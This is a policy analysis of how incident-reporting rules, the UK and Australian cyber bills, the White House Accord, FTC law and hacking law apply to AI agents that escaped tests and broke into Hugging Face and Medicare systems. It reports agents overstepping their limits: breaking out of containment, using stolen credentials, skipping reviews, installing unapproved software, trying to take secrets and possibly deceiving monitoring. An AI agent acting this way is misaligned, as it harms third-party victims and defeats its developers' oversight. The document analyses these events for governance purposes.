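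The ordinary approach of cyber policy partly worked here. Hugging Face detected an intruder and warned the public three days after the attack ended. It may also have had to report the attack under NIS2, which covers many cloud services offered in the EU. If so, it had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and say whether it suspected a malicious act. It could reasonably have said that it did, although as far as anyone knows the act was not malicious.

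No equivalent US duty was in force. Once the CIRCIA rules apply, a company like Hugging Face may have to report such a breach within 72 hours, depending on its size and the rules' final text. Until then, CISA only encourages private companies to report. The incident categories on its updated form include malicious software, deception, insiders and "hacking techniques", according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

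A victim of an AI agent could reasonably choose "hacking techniques", which describes the method but not who or what used it. The form could still be very useful, because its main purpose is to help analysts link attacks on different organisations. If several victims reported the same unusual behaviour in the same week, CISA might realise that one developer's test had gone wrong before the developer noticed.

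OpenAI had a stronger duty to report this event to the AI Office than to report the Medicare one, because the Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks and Hugging Face has offices and many users in Europe. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have made the report due on 25 July. The duty is somewhat uncertain because the agents were partly running on an unreleased model, although signatories promise to track serious incidents over a model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission also couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on such models in July. Any report OpenAI did send would not normally be public.

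In California, whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on whether the agents deceived it. Breaking out of a test and attacking another company is a failure of control, but the law's provision on loss of control didn't apply because the attack apparently killed or injured nobody. The provision on deception might apply if the agents misled OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. If OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that they did, it would have had until 4 August to tell the state. It seems that a safety law should require a company to report an attack by hundreds of its agents on another company, whether or not the agents deceived it.

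For at least four days after the breach became public, Hugging Face could describe the damage but not the cause, while OpenAI held transcripts that would explain it. No one had connected the two sets of records, so other organisations didn't know whether to look for a criminal group, a foreign state or a badly run experiment. Requiring OpenAI to report within hours would not have been enough, because OpenAI first had to realise that the agents were its own. The Medicare case suggests what might have happened if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders or had kept quiet about them.

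Whether OpenAI is liable for either intrusion is a separate matter from whether it had to report it.

### Reports that nobody has to make

No rule in the table requires an AI developer to notify a third party whose system its agent has entered. This is the easiest gap to close. Regulators can learn from a report, but only the victim can change its passwords and check its records. A duty to notify victims could follow the practice the US agencies recommend, with a first notice that includes only the system the agent reached and the time of access.

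Contracts can require some of this reporting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Under China's measures, network operators must similarly use contracts to require their security and maintenance suppliers to report incidents to them. A hospital that buys an AI agent could demand prompt notice if the agent misbehaves, but its contract gives no rights to another organisation that the agent breaks into.

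Finding incidents is harder than reporting them. The Code of Practice tells signatories to look for serious incidents and suggests outside sources such as news stories, police reports and research papers. Those sources would have led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach but not to the Medicare files, which were not in the news. Requiring developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a fixed time would be more useful. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A review would therefore have to combine automated searches with human checks of whatever looks unusual.

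Near misses are even less visible. NIS2 allows voluntary reports of them and the US agencies ask for such reports, but no rule in the table requires a report about a near miss alone. An attempt that a firewall blocked does no harm, and it can show a developer what its agents will try next time. Agents that run day and night may produce thousands of blocked attempts, so developers could report totals regularly and describe only the new or most dangerous kinds in detail.

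NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. The Hugging Face break-in would belong in both parts. Unless the two parts share a reporting form, the victim will report a hacked system, the developer will separately report an agent that acted against instructions, and someone will have to recognize that both reports describe the same event.

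The guide will not create a legal duty to report incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, a bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This requirement would not cover developers that don't sell to the military.

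## Extending cyber law to AI developers in the United Kingdom and Australia

In October 2026, the UK government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make AI developers answer for what their agents do. The government had no frontier AI bill, but the cyber bill had been before Parliament for almost a year and came with regulators, reporting deadlines and enforcement powers. Australia instead plans to put a duty directly on developers, in AI legislation it has not yet introduced.

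The British approach is quicker, but cyber law mostly regulates organisations that run important systems and the companies that supply them. A developer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital may never have dealt with that hospital, so the law may not cover the developer.

### How the Bill works

The Bill updates regulations from 2018 that cover some digital services and operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, these regulations deal with power cuts, equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. Twelve regulators enforce them, each in its own sector.

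The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, extends cyber security rules to data centres, companies that control the electricity use of smart appliances, and managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' computer systems. The government told the House of Lords in July 2026, as reported by Westminster Brief, that data centres above a certain size will count as essential services in their own right because they hold NHS patient records and financial systems. It said managed service providers attract attackers because they have deep access to their customers' systems. Regulators will also be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services and hold them to mandatory security requirements.

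A company that runs a hospital's computers would have to send its regulator a first notice with the basic facts within 24 hours of discovering a serious intrusion, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the NCSC would receive these notices too. The company would then have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them, and keep them informed.

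The duty to tell customers would help the hospital in this example, but not if the intruder were an AI agent being tested at a company the hospital had never heard of, because the hospital would not be that company's customer. A voluntary warning might not work well either. Business Quarter cites a survey for Exclaimer, an email company, in which 46 per cent of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. An unexpected email from an AI company saying that its software had been reading the hospital's files would look more like fraud than most emails do.

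The Bill originally dealt with AI mainly as something attackers use. Managed service providers must keep up with the techniques attackers may use, and the committee debate in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* mentions AI as one of them. If an AI agent attacked without instructions, the victim would still have to report the incident, but the agent's developer had no matching duty.

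### What the AI clause covers

On 12 October, the AI minister told MPs that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He added that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised a specialist team for major incidents involving agents and a review of how the Bill could protect essential services.

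The government tabled its AI clause a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Industry consultation and secondary legislation will follow. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it.

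The Lords added the clause to the Bill. Miller explains in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. On that description, the clause wouldn't cover an ordinary software fault or a criminal's use of a model that works as he wants.

The British wording may be broader than the US definition of a control incident, which excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked. It could cover a hospital that loses control of its agent, whether the cause is a hidden instruction in an email or the agent's own behaviour. If courts and regulators read the clause that way, officials could ask for records before anyone knew whether an attacker was involved.

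Miller, whose company HelmGuard works in AI security, objects to the other half of the phrase because "you can't lose oversight you never had." HelmGuard monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where hardly anyone would look. A business that has never watched its agents could argue that it lost nothing. The argument sounds weak, since such a business has presumably still lost control, but ministers could rule it out by writing the regulations to cover a lack of oversight as well as a loss of it.

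When the Commons debated the clause on 24 November, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the minister for an example of what it would cover. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

For example, a water company might use an AI agent to schedule its pumps. If the agent ignored a pressure limit, a main could burst and several thousand homes could lose their supply. The company would know what happened to the pumps, but the developer might have the record of why the agent did it. The clause should let the government get that record. The minister's hesitation therefore raises more doubt about how well the government had prepared than about whether the clause is useful.

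A harder example is an agent that escapes from a test in California and copies files from a British hospital. The developer has clearly lost control of it, but the clause helps only if the government can demand information from that developer.

### Operators or developers

The Ada Lovelace Institute worried about this before the government tabled the clause. Nuala Polo, the institute's UK policy lead, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the 12 October announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also said that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

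The government's wording gave her some reason for concern. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", a list that did not include developers.

After the clause appeared, Smith (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warning that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. These powers go well beyond the information gathering that Miller describes. The two accounts are compatible if the clause sets a broad outline and leaves ministers to choose the actual powers later, as the promised secondary legislation suggests.

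In Smith's account, the Bill reaches foreign developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, or builds a system on an open-weight one, the developer could count as a critical supplier. This would work for the water company's pumps but badly for the escaped agent, whose developer may supply nothing to the hospital the agent entered. The incidents of 2026 that caused most alarm, at Hugging Face and in Australia's Medicare files, involved agents that came from outside. A power limited to suppliers would miss such cases, so the regulations should cover any developer whose agent causes a significant incident in Britain, whether or not the affected organisation is a customer.

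When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no transcript of what the model did. A regulator could demand information about how the developer trained and tested the model, but only the company that ran it could explain an incident.

Ministers might also use Part 3 of the Bill, which lets them specify activities to regulate and appoint regulators for them. If frontier AI development met the Bill's conditions for such an activity, a future government could regulate it without passing a new Act. That would be fast, but Smith objects to this sort of discretion.

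Her complaint about procedure is fair. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments in the Lords, a week before the debate. She expected that debate to be the only real chance for scrutiny. MPs discussed the clause in November, but by then it was a finished Lords amendment, and they had seen no regulations.

Smith also fears that companies will delay or withhold models from Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures support her point only weakly. The UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' own launch plans. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU could reflect the EU's stricter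 AI law or other differences between the two.

The government has responded to both sides by promising consultation. This may be sensible for technical details, such as how long a developer has to hand over a log, but it is less satisfactory for deciding who has to comply, because an Act can settle that in a sentence.

Some peers wanted clearer powers in the Bill. In UK Parliament's list of amendments, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, refers to standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, which currently tests models by agreement with developers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko also sought statutory powers for the institute, citing the attack on Hugging Face, and that Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Currently, a developer whose model runs in hospitals, power stations and water companies could deal with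 several regulators over the same flaw. Mondaq reports that the government resisted a single regulator.

Telecompaper reports that the government has also proposed limiting the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. British officials could therefore warn Australia or the United States about a rogue agent. Japan and South Korea are not among the permitted countries, although an agent with internet access could reach their systems just as easily.

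### Which near misses count

Narayan said on 12 October that the changes to the Bill would include identifying and reporting near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Miller argues that under the Bill near misses are reported voluntarily, "if at all", even though they are the early warning. When an agent tried and failed to fetch his company's secrets, there was no incident to report.

In the Bill that reached the Lords, an "incident" includes an event capable of having an adverse effect, even if it had none. But the duty to notify generally depends on whether a significant impact is likely. For data centres, the definition also includes an incident that "could have had" a significant impact.

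If an agent in a data centre tried to switch off the cooling and an independent safety system stopped it, the operator would probably have to report the attempt because it could have shut down many services. If an agent in a hospital tried to delete patient records and a permission check stopped it, the hospital would probably not have to report it, because a significant impact would no longer be likely. Others could learn from both incidents, so there is no obvious reason to require a report only from the data centre.

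Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing this difference by narrowing the rules. Her amendments, published by UK Parliament, would delete "could have had" and limit incidents to events likely to have an adverse effect. Operators would then report fewer near misses. This is reasonable for ordinary hacking, since firewalls stop huge numbers of routine attempts. But it would discard some of the most useful evidence about AI agents, because few people yet know how they fail.

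In February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had proposed a better compromise. His amendment in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) would have made operators consider whether an incident involved a kind of AI failure "not previously observed in the relevant sector", even if someone prevented the harm. An operator could ignore a blocked attempt of a familiar type but would have to consider the first of a new type. It would need to know what other operators had seen, so a regulator would have to publish a list.

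No definition will help if operators don't monitor their agents. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting has to come with oversight of agents as they run. He has a commercial interest in this view, but OpenAI's long delay in noticing its agent in Medicare's files supports it.

### The rejected kill switch

Some MPs wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous system as well as learn about it afterwards. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems used in them, in an AI security or operational emergency.

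Sobel is a Labour MP, and the campaign group Control AI backed his plan. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including members of both main parties. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have had to give as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. Before restarting, a data centre would have had to fix the problem and set up monitoring.

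Andrea Miotti, head of Control AI, argued that a country "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders. Peers took up the idea in September. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they called it a "vital safety net".

The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea that month. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or was developed elsewhere.

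This is a strong argument against relying on a switch for protection from foreign attackers. A model running in Texas can attack a British hospital whether or not British data centres are on. The argument is weaker when the dangerous agent is running in Britain. Switching it off there stops that copy, which may be the most important thing to do if it was controlling something physical, such as a power grid.

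Cutting off a whole data centre would also be dangerous. The Bill makes data centres essential services because hospitals and banks depend on them, so a shutdown could cause the kind of disruption the Bill is supposed to prevent. Sobel's option of switching off only the AI system is much better, if somebody has worked out in advance how to separate it from everything else. The exercises he proposed would have helped with that, even if no minister ever ordered a shutdown.

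As introduced, the Bill would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to act when a cyber threat endangers national security. That power might cover some of the same emergencies, but it wouldn't require anyone to install or practise a shutdown.

The NCSC prefers to leave the power to shut down an agent with the organisation that uses it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports the agency's advice that organisations keep a way to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. These organisations know best what depends on the agent, and they can act without waiting for a minister. But this is only guidance, and it doesn't help the victim of somebody else's agent.

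*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that businesses raised a separate worry about dependence on foreign technology. In June, MPs had already rejected a related proposal to require a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

### The Bill's progress and the National Cyber Action Plan

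The Bill was not yet law at the start of December. The Commons debated it on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before it becomes an Act. Ministers will then have to consult and write the regulations, so developers are unlikely to face new duties under the AI clause for some time.

The government also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for December. Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, dated 3 December, announced some of its contents, including a ban on ransom payments by hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure. CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* reports that all businesses except small ones will have to tell the authorities about a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering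 it, and must also say if they pay. The government expected to launch the full plan the following week, and it intends to pass the ransomware measures through a separate National Security Bill.

These duties fall on victims, which suits ransomware because criminals reveal the attack when they demand money, whereas an AI agent can copy files without the victim noticing. The government also put £60 million into a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence. Those agents will need access to important systems to be useful, so the government will also have to prepare for losing control of them.

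### Australia's plan

Australia began with duties on AI developers. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a review into OpenAI's intrusion at Medicare. The recommendations include requiring AI companies to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. "Misaligned behaviour" means a model acts against what its developers or users intend. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* adds that companies will have to report immediately and open their models for evaluation.

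A duty of this kind would have suited the Medicare case much better than the British clause. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion when it learned of it in August, without waiting for an official to discover an incident and ask about it. The word "or" could also cover near misses, since a model can misbehave without harming anyone's computer system. But models misbehave in small ways all the time, and requiring an immediate report of each case would overwhelm the regulator, so the bill will need a threshold for reporting.

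OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report data breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. Their support makes a law easier to pass, although this duty would be narrower than one to report misaligned behaviour.

Who receives the reports will affect how much companies disclose. The Australian Signals Directorate, which combines foreign intelligence with cyber defence, has the technical skill to use an urgent report. A 2024 cyber security bill limited how the directorate may use information that companies give it about incidents. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains that some organisations had held back information because they feared regulators or the police might use their reports against them.

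AI developers will have the same fear. Albanese also wants an AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties", and his government will consider changing the criminal law for serious misconduct. A developer that expects its first warning to become evidence against it will have its lawyers review it first. Australia could let the directorate take urgent reports under limited-use rules, have the regulator investigate separately, and heavily penalise developers that fail to report at all.

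None of this is in force. Albanese's government had not introduced a bill when he made the announcement, and it plans to bring the AI legislation to Parliament in 2027. Until then, OpenAI could discover another intrusion into an Australian government system and decide for itself when to report it.

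## What makes a voluntary promise binding

While Australia and the United Kingdom work on legal duties for AI developers, the US government still relies mostly on promises. The main one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He is right about the Accord, which creates no regulatory requirements. But other laws can attach consequences to a promise, as they have for companies' promises about data security.

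### The Accord and its deadlines

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft, which had accepted the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. The Accord contains four main promises, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for them, as CNA (2026) reports.

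| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent unintended hacking or access | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
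| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Only the first promise directly concerns unauthorised access to computer systems. The other three are ways of checking that a company keeps it.

The December wording is weaker than the Accord's. Companies are now to ensure that models don't access systems in "unexpected" ways, whereas the Accord uses "unintended". After the break-ins of summer 2026, a developer could hardly call another one unexpected, though it would still be unintended. An auditor who took the new word literally would therefore leave out break-ins that had become common enough to expect.

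The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they agree, auditors at two companies could both report that the controls work but mean different things by it.

### Deceptive claims and the FTC

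The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it doesn't need an AI law to do so. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

Breaking a promise isn't automatically deceptive, because the company may have meant to keep it. The agency has a much easier case if the company claims to have kept a promise it broke. Suppose a developer tells hospitals in a brochure that an independent auditor has checked the controls on its agents. If the auditor only sat through a presentation, the brochure is misleading, whatever the legal status of the Accord.

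The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) revealed the subpoenas in *Scoop* the next day, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question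 senior executives under oath. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

Deception is a poor fit for the intrusions themselves, because victims such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, didn't rely on anything the developers had claimed. The FTC would instead have to argue that the developer's conduct was unfair, meaning that it caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. People whose medical records sit on a hacked server could not have avoided the injury. Substantial injury to consumers would be harder to show when an agent copied a company's internal test data.

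The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. He is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The two roles could conflict. State attorneys general can act without him. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in mid-October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, although their case concerns young users and mental health rather than hacking.

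### How voluntary security standards gained force

The FTC's power over poor data security was in dispute until its case against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham had promised in its privacy policy to use standard protections such as encryption and firewalls, but the FTC alleged that it stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and left out firewalls at critical points.

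Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority to treat weak cybersecurity as unfair, and that it had never told companies what security they needed. In August 2015 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that Congress had deliberately left "unfair" broad, and that a company could work out from the legal test that it had to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better protection. They also noted that an FTC guidebook published in 2007 had advised against many of the practices at issue in the case. The guidebook was not binding, but it made it harder for Wyndham to claim surprise. That December the company settled, accepting a security programme and annual audits for 20 years, without a fine.

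The ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required "reasonable" security without specifying what LabMD had to do. An agency therefore needs concrete standards to refer to if its orders are to hold up in court.

Cybersecurity policy already had a voluntary framework for managing risk. President Obama directed NIST to write it in 2013, and NIST published it the following year. The framework organises security work into broad functions, such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them, and refers to more detailed standards for each.

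Other institutions then attached consequences to the framework. FTC staff explained in 2016 that a company could not strictly "comply" with it, but that the framework's approach matched what the agency looked for in its own cases. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that does not require businesses to follow the framework, but gives them a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to it or a similar standard.

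AI developers may be at the start of a similar process. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. They build on the current version of the NIST framework and are much more specific than the Accord. Where the Accord has "robust" controls, the agencies recommend that developers:

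- give an agent only the access it needs, and route its traffic through a monitored gateway to a list of approved destinations
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup
- keep agents from interfering with the systems that monitor them
- automatically stop an agent that oversteps, and pause similar ones
- restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it

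A regulator or judge who wanted to know what "robust" means could start with this list. The comparison with cybersecurity is limited, though, because nobody has yet shown that the October practices will contain a very capable agent. A developer could follow them carefully and the agent could still break out. Encryption and firewalls, by contrast, were familiar by 2008, and a court could see that a hotel chain had neglected them.

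### Reasonable care in lawsuits

Someone harmed by an AI agent could also sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The legal scholars in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* think civil cases are more promising than criminal ones, partly because the burden of proof is lower. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says OpenAI could argue that the July break-in had no precedent, but later defendants will not be able to. Proving that a developer could have foreseen such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

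The Accord could serve as evidence in such a case. It shows that the largest US developers consider independent audits and controls against unintended hacking to be feasible and "critical", so a signatory that skipped them would struggle to argue that they are excessive. A developer that met the industry's standard could still lose. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

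A company's promises can be used against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The same applies to its records. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, advise companies to document who approved each reduction in safeguards and why. They present this as a defence because it can show that the company weighed the risk, but it could also show that someone noticed the risk and went ahead.

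Victims also face practical obstacles to suing. Many US states restrict negligence claims for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage, and the cost of investigating a break-in is usually such a loss. Some victims would rather not sue, and without a case, courts can't set a standard for others. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold the companies accountable, but that his company would not take legal action for the time being.

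Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to decide whether a developer had taken enough care. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. US law generally holds tiger owners liable for injuries the animal causes even if the cage was securely locked. If courts or legislators treated AI agents the same way, a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had kept the Accord, though it would still have a strong reason to prevent break-ins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

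### Government contracts and state audits

A government can turn a voluntary standard into a duty by putting it in a contract. The Defense Department has done this by requiring contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet a set of NIST security requirements. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that falsely claims to meet them can owe up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity terms in defense and NASA contracts.

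Agencies could do the same with the Accord by buying AI only from developers whose auditor had confirmed that the controls work. Each developer would then have to certify this. No purchasing rule seems to require it yet. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation includes a "procurement gate", and its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* treats existing voluntary commitments as building blocks for such a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate and the audits depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. Common audit standards are an obvious one, because without them officials cannot tell whether an audit was thorough or lenient.

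Government purchasing power also influences only companies that want to sell to the government, and officials can abuse it. The Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk shows how much damage such a large buyer can do to a company it is in a dispute with. Publishing the criteria for these decisions would make such abuse harder.

State laws can bind developers whether or not they sell to the government. In their survey of state AI laws, Crowell & Moring single out Illinois, where SB 315 requires safety audits. California signed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, whereas the Accord lets each company decide who is qualified to audit.

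California's SB 53 could also make a promise binding, because it holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits materially false statements about whether they comply. If a developer wrote the Accord's audits into its framework, the state could seek a penalty if it skipped one. A developer can avoid this by leaving the audits out, or by amending the framework later, though it must publish and justify any amendment. For now, this seems the most direct way to make the Accord enforceable, at least for the severe risks that SB 53 covers.

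### Why hacking law fits badly

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems the obvious law to use when an agent breaks into a server, but its main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

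No employee is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that a corporation's criminal guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that the law doesn't treat AI as having intent. Attributing an agent's "knowledge" to the company would also give strange results. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, which would look incriminating. Anthropic had mistakenly told its models that everything around them was a simulation, so on the same theory it would have a good defence for a similar break-in.

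Cohen and colleagues propose a way round this. One of the Act's offences covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a capable hacking agent with internet access and its safeguards off could be reckless. But the recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage. The person must still have accessed the computer intentionally, and disabling an agent's safeguards isn't the same as intending it to enter a stranger's server.

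Their precedents have the same weakness. In both cases the defendant sent out the software on purpose, whereas OpenAI had at least tried to keep its agents contained. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. Morris hadn't meant to cause the damage, but he had designed the program to get into other people's machines. In the other case, an owner accused Porsche of damaging a car's equipment with a remote software update.

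A ruling of 4 August 2026 clarified who accesses a computer when an AI system acts for someone, though in a very different situation. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals court treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The judges reached this conclusion because requests went from the user's browser to Amazon and never directly from Perplexity's servers. They did not decide whether the same would hold for other designs.

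When a developer tests its own agents, no outside customer is acting as the user. Treating the agent as a tool would then suggest that the developer itself accessed the system. That would help a prosecutor prove access, which is one element of the offence, but not intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents, a further incident would be "knowing". This is a good argument in negligence cases, where foreseeing a risk is often sufficient. It is less convincing in criminal law, because knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular computer. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Act as it stands.

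Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", but an order can't change what counts as illegal. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would exclude the known cases. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a suspicion that prosecutors would be more eager to act if the agents had come from a Chinese company. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they must first prove a violation, so they face the same problem with intent.

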